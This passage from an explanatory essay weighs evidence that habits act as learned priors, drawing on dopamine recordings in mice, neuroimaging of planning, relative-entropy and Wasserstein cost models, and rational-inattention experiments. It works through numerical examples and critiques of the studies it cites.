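The dopamine signal strengthened a link between a sound and an action rather than a general tendency to go left or right. When mice chose freely, without a sound to guide them, extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum did not bias their choices, although extra dopamine in the ventral striatum did. If the tail stored a single prior for all situations, the extra dopamine there should have shifted free choices too. The result therefore fits a separate prior for each situation much better than the single average in Grau-Moya and Braun's model.

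This training signal depends on the cue, as habits do, which solves one problem for the theory but makes another worse. *Action prediction error*, a preprint of the work, attributes the benefit of repetition to a less complex policy. Repeating one action everywhere does make a policy less complex, but learning a different response to each of two sounds does not, because it takes one bit, like the driver's fixed turns at two junctions. Any effort that the links save must come from easier retrieval, which policy complexity doesn't measure.

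The recordings could also help to measure λ, the rate at which the prior changes, which the theory does not specify. The average fall in the dopamine signal looked roughly exponential, as the model predicts. If the signal is an action prediction error, the speed of that fall gives an estimate of λ for each mouse that does not depend on the mouse's later choices.

### Doubts about the signal

The evidence does not yet connect the signal to habit in the strict sense. None of the manipulations made the water worthless, so they don't show that the trained links persist after the reward loses its value. When the work appeared in May 2025, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre said the team was still testing whether habits depend on the action prediction error.

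In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, Nathaniel Daw points to another gap. Dopamine drops below its usual level when an expected reward fails to arrive. If dopamine in the tail signals a true prediction error, it should also drop when the animal withholds an expected action. In the running average, such a drop would weaken the prior. If the stored probability of going left is 0.9 and the mouse stays still, the error for going left is −0.9. Stephenson-Jones replies that withholding a movement often means tensing muscles, which may itself produce a positive signal. That may be so, but it makes the prediction hard to test.

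Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the threat and action signals. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) offer a more general account of dopamine, partly to explain the tail. They propose that dopamine trains animals to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy, which is the trade-off in the information-cost model. So far they have supported this with simulations. *Entropy regularised reinforcement learning reconciles aversive and action prediction errors*, their later paper, proposes a related account of both the threat and action signals.

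Greenstreet and colleagues also suggest that all movement-related dopamine in the striatum may consist of action prediction errors. A study of mice described in Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior* makes this doubtful, because striatal dopamine depended on whether the animal was moving towards or away from a goal. Prediction errors without reward are also not limited to habits. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. An animal would build a map for planning by learning which cue follows which, so a value-free signal could train the planner as well as the prior.

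### Activity that grows with the departure

There is less evidence for a brain signal that tracks the cost of leaving the prior. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* (Schach, Lindner and Braun, 2022) looked for such a signal in 19 people. In a scanner, participants saw one, two or four possible targets, each two to four button presses away. After a delay of about 15 seconds, a frame marked the correct target, and they had three seconds to enter its button sequence.

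The researchers compared two accounts of the delay, one in which people only remembered the targets and planned later, and one in which they planned a route to every target in advance. For each account, they calculated how much information memory and planning would take in each of the 12 conditions. They measured planning information as the change from a prior over all action sequences to the sequences that suited the targets. For advance planning, they added up this information for every route.

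Adding information about advance planning better explained activity in the superior parietal lobule, an area towards the top and back of the brain, and in the other planning areas examined, including premotor cortex at the front. It did not help in primary visual cortex, the control area. In the left superior parietal lobule, it improved the fit for 16 of the 19 people. Models that limited how much information each person could process also fitted better than models without a limit, and they better predicted conditions left out of the fit. The fitted limits partly predicted each person's accuracy (correlation 0.52, p = 0.024).

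That last result is the most impressive, because it links the brain data to behaviour that the model had not been fitted to. But the study compares one information model with another, and a simpler measure of work might fit the data as well. Suppose each press is a choice among four equally likely buttons, which takes 2 bits. One route of four presses then takes 8 bits, and four routes of two presses take 16. Counting the presses to plan gives 4 and 8, the same ratio. Activity also fitted about as well when Schach and colleagues modelled its rise as a curve instead of a straight line, so the results are weak evidence about exactly how much effort each bit takes.

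More importantly for the theory, the study's prior came from the researchers' model of the task, not from a habit that participants had built up. To show that brain activity grows as people depart further from a *learned* prior, experimenters would have to train participants on some sequences far more than others, then compare activity when participants plan a common and a rare sequence of the same length.

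Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, came closer by estimating the prior from the animal's own choices. They reanalysed 55 sessions in which five mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right. The pattern varied from faint to clear, and in each block of trials one side gave twice as much water as the other. They calculated the information cost of each choice from Lai and Gershman's response-time equation, log(p(a|s)/p₀(a)), setting p₀(a) to how often the mouse made that choice across the session. They used this cost, the amount of water and its expected value to predict how strongly dopamine neurons responded to the outcome.

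A higher information penalty went with a weaker dopamine response (t = −15.5), and leaving the penalty out made the model 228 points worse on a score that penalises complexity. This is what we would expect if the brain subtracts the penalty from reward while it learns, as Wu and Sims's MI-SARSA does. The researchers measured dopamine after the water arrived, so the result is not evidence of harder work during the choice.

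An ordinary reward prediction error could also explain this result. If a mouse chooses each side half the time, a clear pattern that it gets right 95 per cent of the time has a cost of 0.64 nats, and a faint one that it gets right 60 per cent of the time has a cost of 0.18. The mouse is also more confident after a clear pattern, so a reward is less surprising and the prediction error would be smaller. Gershman and Lak controlled for the average reward of each choice given the pattern, but a correct choice earned water whether the pattern was faint or clear, so this average may not capture the mouse's confidence. Comparing common and rare responses to equally clear patterns would separate the two explanations, provided both responses earned the same amount of water.

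The signal in the tail also grows when a mouse departs from its usual response, but it should level off as the response becomes rarer, while the information cost keeps rising. Suppose a mouse takes an action whose prior probability is 0.5, 0.1, or 0.01. The action prediction error is 0.5, 0.9, or 0.99, and the information needed to become certain of that action is 1, 3.3, or 6.6 bits. Recordings of very rare responses could therefore show whether the signal measures a cost as well as training the prior.

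### Separate regions and separate systems

The lesion results, which looked like strong evidence for two decision systems, could also come from a single calculation that draws on two brain regions. In the free-energy formula, an animal that loses the prior chooses by utility alone and looks goal-directed, while one that can no longer compute utility acts on the prior and looks habitual. So both accounts predict that a lesion can remove one pattern of behaviour and leave the other. Likewise, finding both model-free and model-based signals in the brain during the two-step task does not show that each kind of computation can produce a choice by itself.

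Partly silencing the store would be more revealing than destroying it. Suppose an experimenter silences it enough to lower the prior log-odds of the usual action by 1. Under the formula, the log-odds of choosing that action also fall by 1, whatever the utilities are. If instead only one system controls each choice, the intervention should have a large effect when the habit system is in control and almost none when the planner is.

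One result from the mice does favour a handover. In expert animals, silencing the tail of the striatum with a drug severely impaired performance, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not. Silencing the tail's neurons with light had no significant effect early in training, and its effect grew once mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time. If utility still contributed at β = 2, a mouse that lost its prior should have been right 88 per cent of the time. The learned-prior theory can account for a larger drop only if β had fallen with practice, and it doesn't explain why β would fall. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the reward-trained links from sounds to actions weaken once reward becomes predictable, and the repetition-trained links take over. This model needs no arbiter, but it contains two learners that can each control behaviour.

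The causal evidence comes from rats and mice, and the best evidence for the training signal comes from mice doing a single task with two sounds. There are signs of something similar in primates. Greenstreet and colleagues cite findings that dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the caudate, the corresponding region, do not respond to differences in reward, and that links between stimuli and actions in this region last more than 100 days without reinforcement. If the prior is a running average, it should persist like this when an animal has no occasion to choose, because it changes only when the animal acts. The evidence in people is correlational. Johri and colleagues suggest stimulating the putamen without surgery to test whether its activity affects control or only accompanies it.

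## Is relative entropy the right measure of the cost of thinking?

Brain recordings do not yet show how much effort a bit of deliberation takes, so the case for relative entropy still rests mainly on theory. Ortega and Braun derived it by assuming that a change made in two steps has the same total cost as one made all at once. Gottwald and Braun (2019) assume less in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*. They describe a decision as a series of small steps, each of which slightly reduces uncertainty about what to do, and work out which measures of cost fit that description.

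### Costs that rise with every step

With an even prior, an elementary step of deliberation moves probability from one action to another that is already at least as likely. If the prior is uneven, the action gaining probability must instead have at least as high a ratio of current to prior probability as the one losing it. Any measure that rises with every such step can serve as a cost, whether the resource is time, calories or electricity.

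Relative entropy meets this condition, but so do many other measures. Gottwald and Braun prove that relative entropy is the only one, apart from a change of units, for which splitting a decision into stages leaves the total unchanged. For a large family of other measures, splitting a decision never increases the total.

Suppose one of 16 equally likely actions is right. Finding it takes four bits, whether the person picks it out at once or halves the options four times. The rejection sampler needs 16 draws on average to find it at once, but only two for each halving, or eight in all. This saving requires being able to tell which half contains the right action. Gottwald and Braun therefore suggest that relative entropy is the part of the cost that no better strategy can remove, though they have not proved this for every cost function.

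They do prove that if the prior and the utilities stay fixed, increasing β in the exponential formula moves the policy along a path on which every admissible cost rises. Someone further along the path therefore uses more of the resource, whatever it is.

This guarantee does not cover comparisons between situations, which the theory needs in order to explain fast and slow choice. In the example with a prior of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, at β = 2, the policy moves 0.59 bits from the prior when B is right and 0.09 bits when A is right. Other admissible costs reverse the order. One of them cubes the ratio of each action's prior probability to its posterior probability and averages the results, weighted by the prior. This cost is about 4 when B is right and 31 when A is right, because it rises steeply as an action's probability approaches zero, and B's probability falls to 0.015 when A is right. So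 the prediction that people are slower when they go against their prior depends on relative entropy or something like it, and does not follow from elementary steps alone.

### Impossible actions and neighbouring actions

If the prior gives an action a probability of zero, relative entropy makes that action infinitely costly. Gottwald and Braun accept this because they treat such an action as one the decision-maker has already eliminated. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, consider the infinite cost a flaw. They also object that relative entropy ignores how similar actions are.

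They propose replacing relative entropy with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It treats the prior as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to rearrange them into the posterior policy, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees on 80 per cent of occasions, and to each of 18, 19, 21 and 22 degrees on 5 per cent.

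| New policy | Relative entropy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 21 degrees | 4.3 bits | 1.1 |
| Always 22 degrees | 4.3 bits | 2.0 |
| Always 25 degrees | Infinite | 5.0 |

Relative entropy from the person's usual behaviour is the same for 21 and 22 degrees, but the Wasserstein distance is nearly twice as large for 22 as for 21. The Wasserstein distance is larger still for 25, which is possible under this measure.

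Evans and colleagues illustrate the idea with data from a game in which groups of four people decided, over 20 rounds, how many of 40 tokens to put into a common pot. Most changes from one round to the next were smaller than five tokens, and increases were about as common as decreases, so the small changes were not just a gradual drift towards the selfish choice of contributing nothing. People seem to stay near their last choice, but Evans and colleagues did not fit a decision model to the data, so they have not shown that a Wasserstein cost predicts choices better than relative entropy does.

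Relative entropy can also reflect the similarity between actions if the prior does. Suppose a person's usual settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, and the new settings follow the same curve shifted by d degrees. The relative entropy is then d²/2 nats, which is 0.5 for a shift of one degree and 12.5 for a shift of five. Any setting remains possible, but distant ones take more deliberation. This works only if the learner generalises from one action to its neighbours. A prior based only on counts of past choices gives 23 and 35 degrees the same probability if the person has never used either.

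The Wasserstein cost has a more serious problem. People's choices shift gradually with both time and reward, which the exponential formula predicts and the Wasserstein cost does not. With a fixed penalty per unit of distance, the best policy moves all the prior probability on each option to wherever utility minus the penalty for moving is highest. If B is better than A by 1 and lies one unit away, the person always chooses B when the penalty is below 1 and stays at the prior when it is above 1. A fixed limit on total distance would allow part of the probability to move, but raising the stakes would then have no effect on choices.

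### The work of finding the utilities

Relative entropy also leaves out the work of evaluating each action, as when a driver compares several routes and then takes the usual one. The rejection sampler counts each draw as one step, even if evaluating the action means imagining a long chain of consequences. In chess or route planning, that evaluation may be most of the deliberation.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, offer a partial answer, in which a default policy makes the utilities themselves cheaper to compute. Planning is hard because the value of a turn depends on which turn comes next, and so on down the line. An ordinary planner has to find the best action at every later junction before it can evaluate the first. Linear reinforcement learning, which Piray and Daw adapted from the engineer Emanuel Todorov's work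 on control, instead assumes that later choices will roughly follow the default, and penalises departures from it by their relative entropy. The values of all the places on the map then follow from one equation:

$$e^{\beta v}=M\,P\,e^{\beta r}$$

Here v lists the value of each place along the way and r lists the rewards at the possible goals. P gives the default probability of stepping from each place to each goal. M records how closely the places are connected under the default policy, including any costs of travelling between them. If a reward changes, M and P stay the same, so the planner only has to repeat the multiplication.

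Suppose a driver turns left or right at each of two junctions, which gives four possible destinations. Two right turns lead home, which is worth 4, and the other three destinations are worth 0. By default the driver turns each way half the time, β is 1, and there is no penalty for driving. The value of going left at the first junction is 0. The value of going right is the logarithm of the average of e⁰ and e⁴, which is 3.3. This is close to the true value of 4, although the driver never worked out which second turn was best. The driver turns right 97 per cent of the time. If the default at the first junction were 90 per cent left, because the driver used to live that way, the driver would still turn right 76 per cent of the time.

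In simulations with seven successive two-way choices and random costs, this method came close to the best possible routes. Piray and Daw also let the default adapt slowly to an agent's choices over 1,000 trips through a building with four rooms. The trained default helped when the goal moved within the same room but hurt when it moved to another room, because the agent tended to enter the old room first.

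The method gives up some accuracy and generality in return:

- **Control over outcomes.** The equation assumes that each action reliably leads to one place. Suppose one door leads to a gamble between winning 10 and losing 10, and another leads to something better on average. Linear reinforcement learning chooses the gamble, because it plans as if it could steer towards the win. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make the same mistake or avoid it by planning more slowly, which nobody had tested when they wrote.
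- **Several goals.** The equation works only if the task ends when the agent reaches a goal. A person with three errands has to treat them as separate trips or count some of them as stops along the way.
- **Freedom from the default.** The bias fades as β grows, but the calculation then multiplies very small probabilities by very large exponentials, which may demand more precision than neurons have.

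The decision maker also has to build the map, M. If a road closes, M changes, although Piray and Daw show that a small correction can update it without a full recalculation.

Linear reinforcement learning gives relative entropy a different justification, because its shortcut depends on the form of the penalty. But the penalty no longer represents the work of thinking. The multiplication is the same size whether home is on the usual route or off it, so it does not explain why the unfamiliar choice would take longer. Linear reinforcement learning explains how someone could plan with little computation and still be biased by habit, but it does not make relative entropy a measure of the time spent finding utilities.

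### Low stakes or few resources?

Because choices depend only on the product of β and utility, two people can behave identically for different reasons. One may have a β of 4 and value the reward at 0.5, while the other has a β of 1 and values it at 2. Doubling the reward would not tell them apart, since both should improve by the same amount.

An experimenter can still test whether β stays constant within a person by varying only the stakes. If β is constant, the log-odds of a correct choice start at the prior log-odds and rise in proportion to the reward. If people can instead use only a fixed number of bits, the reward makes no difference. The experimenter can also hold the reward fixed and shorten the deadline, which should lower β.

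The test requires a reward whose utility the experimenter can scale. Money may not work, because forty dollars may not be worth twice as much to someone as twenty. Economists therefore pay in points that each add the same amount to the chance of winning a fixed prize. According to expected utility theory, doubling the chance of winning doubles the value of the reward.

### Costly attention in the laboratory

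Economists have tested a closely related cost in work on *rational inattention*, the theory that people choose how much information to take in by weighing its benefit against its cost. In the usual version, the Shannon model, the cost is proportional to the mutual information between the situation and what a person learns about it. If each thing the person might learn leads to one action, this mutual information equals the policy complexity. The Shannon model therefore predicts the same choices as the information-cost model with the best possible prior.

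*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) found that people adjust their attention to incentives, but not as a constant cost per bit implies. The figures below come from Dean and Neligh's 2018 working paper of the same title. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose an action whose payoff depended on how many were red. They had no deadline and could have counted the balls, so their errors reflect how much effort they were willing to make.

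One experiment varied only the stakes. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, equally often, and 52 people earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a correct answer. Each point added one percentage point to their chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67 per cent at 5 points to 71 per cent at 40 and 75 per cent at 95. This rise rules out a fixed budget of bits, but it is much smaller than a constant β predicts. With a constant β, 67 per cent at 5 points implies more than 99 per cent at 40. Between 5 and 95 points, the stakes rose 19-fold but the log-odds of a correct answer rose by only about half. The response was similarly weak in Kool and colleagues' two-step experiment, where a fivefold increase in stakes raised the influence of value by at most a third.

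Averaging could explain part of this, because a group that mixes attentive and inattentive people responds less steeply than its members do. But the pattern also appeared within individuals. Of 221 comparisons between two reward levels for the same person, accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 and too quickly in eight. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that differences in difficulty between screens could have a similar effect, though they expect those differences to be small with 100 balls.

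Another experiment varied the number of options across two blocks of trials, presented in random order. In one block, 28 people chose between a sure 50 points and an action b that gave a little less than 50 in the first of two situations and a little more in the second, such as 40 and 55. When b was the better option, they chose it 28 per cent of the time. In the other block, they could also choose an action c that gave 100 points in the first situation and nothing in the second. This made it worth finding out which situation had come up, and people chose b 56 per cent of the time in the situation that favoured it.

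The exponential formula can't produce this difference with a fixed prior, because an extra action only takes probability away from the others, but it can with the best prior for each set of options. At β = 0.05 per point, that prior puts all its probability on the sure 50 points when there are two options, and splits it about evenly between b and c when there are three. The chance of choosing b when b is right is then 0 with two options and 94 per cent with three. So either people's priors adjusted within the 75 trials they had with each set of options, which is faster than an everyday habit changes, or people were not starting from a learned prior.

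The best prior also implies that people should sometimes stop looking. In the earlier example where A is right 80 per cent of the time, someone with β below ln 4 should always choose A. Dean and Neligh tested this kind of threshold by telling 54 people that one situation would occur 50, 60, 75 or 85 per cent of the time. They used each person's accuracy at even odds to predict when that person should stop. Of those predicted to stop, between 27 and 35 per cent did, compared with 0 to 13 per cent of those predicted to keep looking. Even among people whose accuracy put them clearly below the threshold, no more than 46 per cent stopped. The threshold therefore helps predict who stops, but most people kept looking when, under the Shannon model, it wasn't worth the effort.

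Relative entropy fails most clearly when situations are similar. In the last experiment, 23 people earned $10 for saying correctly whether more than 50 balls were red, and the number varied around 50. In the Shannon model, only payoffs matter, so people should make as many errors with 60 red balls as with 51. Instead, each additional ball away from 50 raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The learned-prior theory makes the same wrong prediction as the Shannon model, because its policy depends on the situation only through the utilities. Relative entropy leaves out the work of finding out which action pays, which is harder with 51 red balls than with 60.

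Two changes to the cost correct most of these problems. The first raises mutual information to a power, so that each additional bit costs more than the last. With a power of about 4, it fitted the stakes experiment much better (a score of 55 compared with 379, where lower is better). This version keeps the exponential formula but lets β fall as a person takes in more information. The quadratic cost that Liu, Gershman and Bari estimated also supports this change. The second, which Hébert and Woodford proposed, adds a separate cost for telling neighbouring situations apart. A cost of this kind best described 73 per cent of the participants in the last experiment.

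Relative entropy therefore describes how a policy shifts better than it measures the cost of thinking. All these methods also infer that cost from behaviour by assuming that people think the right amount given the cost. In the stakes experiment, 81 per cent of people showed no significant violation of the conditions for having *some* consistent cost of attention. The assumption holds less well elsewhere. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the loss of time for later ones. Skilled players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people would pay to make a task less demanding. People would pay more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it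 would be if they judged their own attention costs correctly.

### Paying for reasoning and learning from experience

In *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, Ilut and Valchev (2024) assign a cost to reasoning about the values of actions, which relative entropy between policies leaves out. In their economic model, people do not know how good each action is, and they learn about it in two ways. They learn from experience at no cost, by acting and seeing what follows. They can also reason about the values of actions, at a cost proportional to how much the reasoning reduces their uncertainty about those values. What they learn about one action in one situation also changes their estimates for similar actions and situations.

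In each period, the person proceeds as follows:

1. Update the estimated values using the outcome of the last action.
2. If the remaining uncertainty is above a threshold, reason until it falls to the threshold. Otherwise, do not reason at all.
3. Choose an action with the softmax rule, more randomly when more uncertainty remains, because there is more to learn from trying things out.

The threshold is higher when reasoning is more costly and lower when the person dislikes uncertainty more. Suppose the threshold is a variance of 0.1. If experience has left the person's estimate of an action's value with a variance of 0.4, they reason until it falls to 0.1, which takes one bit. If experience has already reduced the variance to 0.08, they act at once. Familiar choices are therefore fast because the person is already sure of the values, whereas in the learned-prior theory they are fast because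 the usual action is already likely.

| | Learned prior | Ilut and Valchev |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirming that the usual action is best** | Costs almost nothing | Costs as much as any other equal reduction in uncertainty |
| **Two actions with equal estimated values, one more frequent** | The person favours the frequent one | The person has no preference |
| **Once the values are certain** | Choices stay random at any finite β | The person always picks the best action |

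Because of the first prediction, Ilut and Valchev's model better accounts for the driver who compares several routes and keeps to the usual one. The second prediction counts against the model, since Lai and Gershman's participants slightly favoured a frequent key over an equally rewarded one. The model also has trouble explaining why people are slow to choose between equally good options. When two estimates are close, trying the apparently worse action loses little, so reasoning to remove the uncertainty gains less.

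Ilut and Valchev expect the model to explain some puzzles about household spending, such as why people's past income shocks affect what they spend years later, and why similar households respond differently to a change in income. In the model, two people with the same history can reach different conclusions by reasoning and carry them into later decisions. Ilut and Valchev do not test these applications. They also suggest adding a constant amount of randomness to choice so that the model would include policy compression. That would keep choices random after the values become certain, but it would not make people favour what they have often done before, because the softmax rule does not include a prior.
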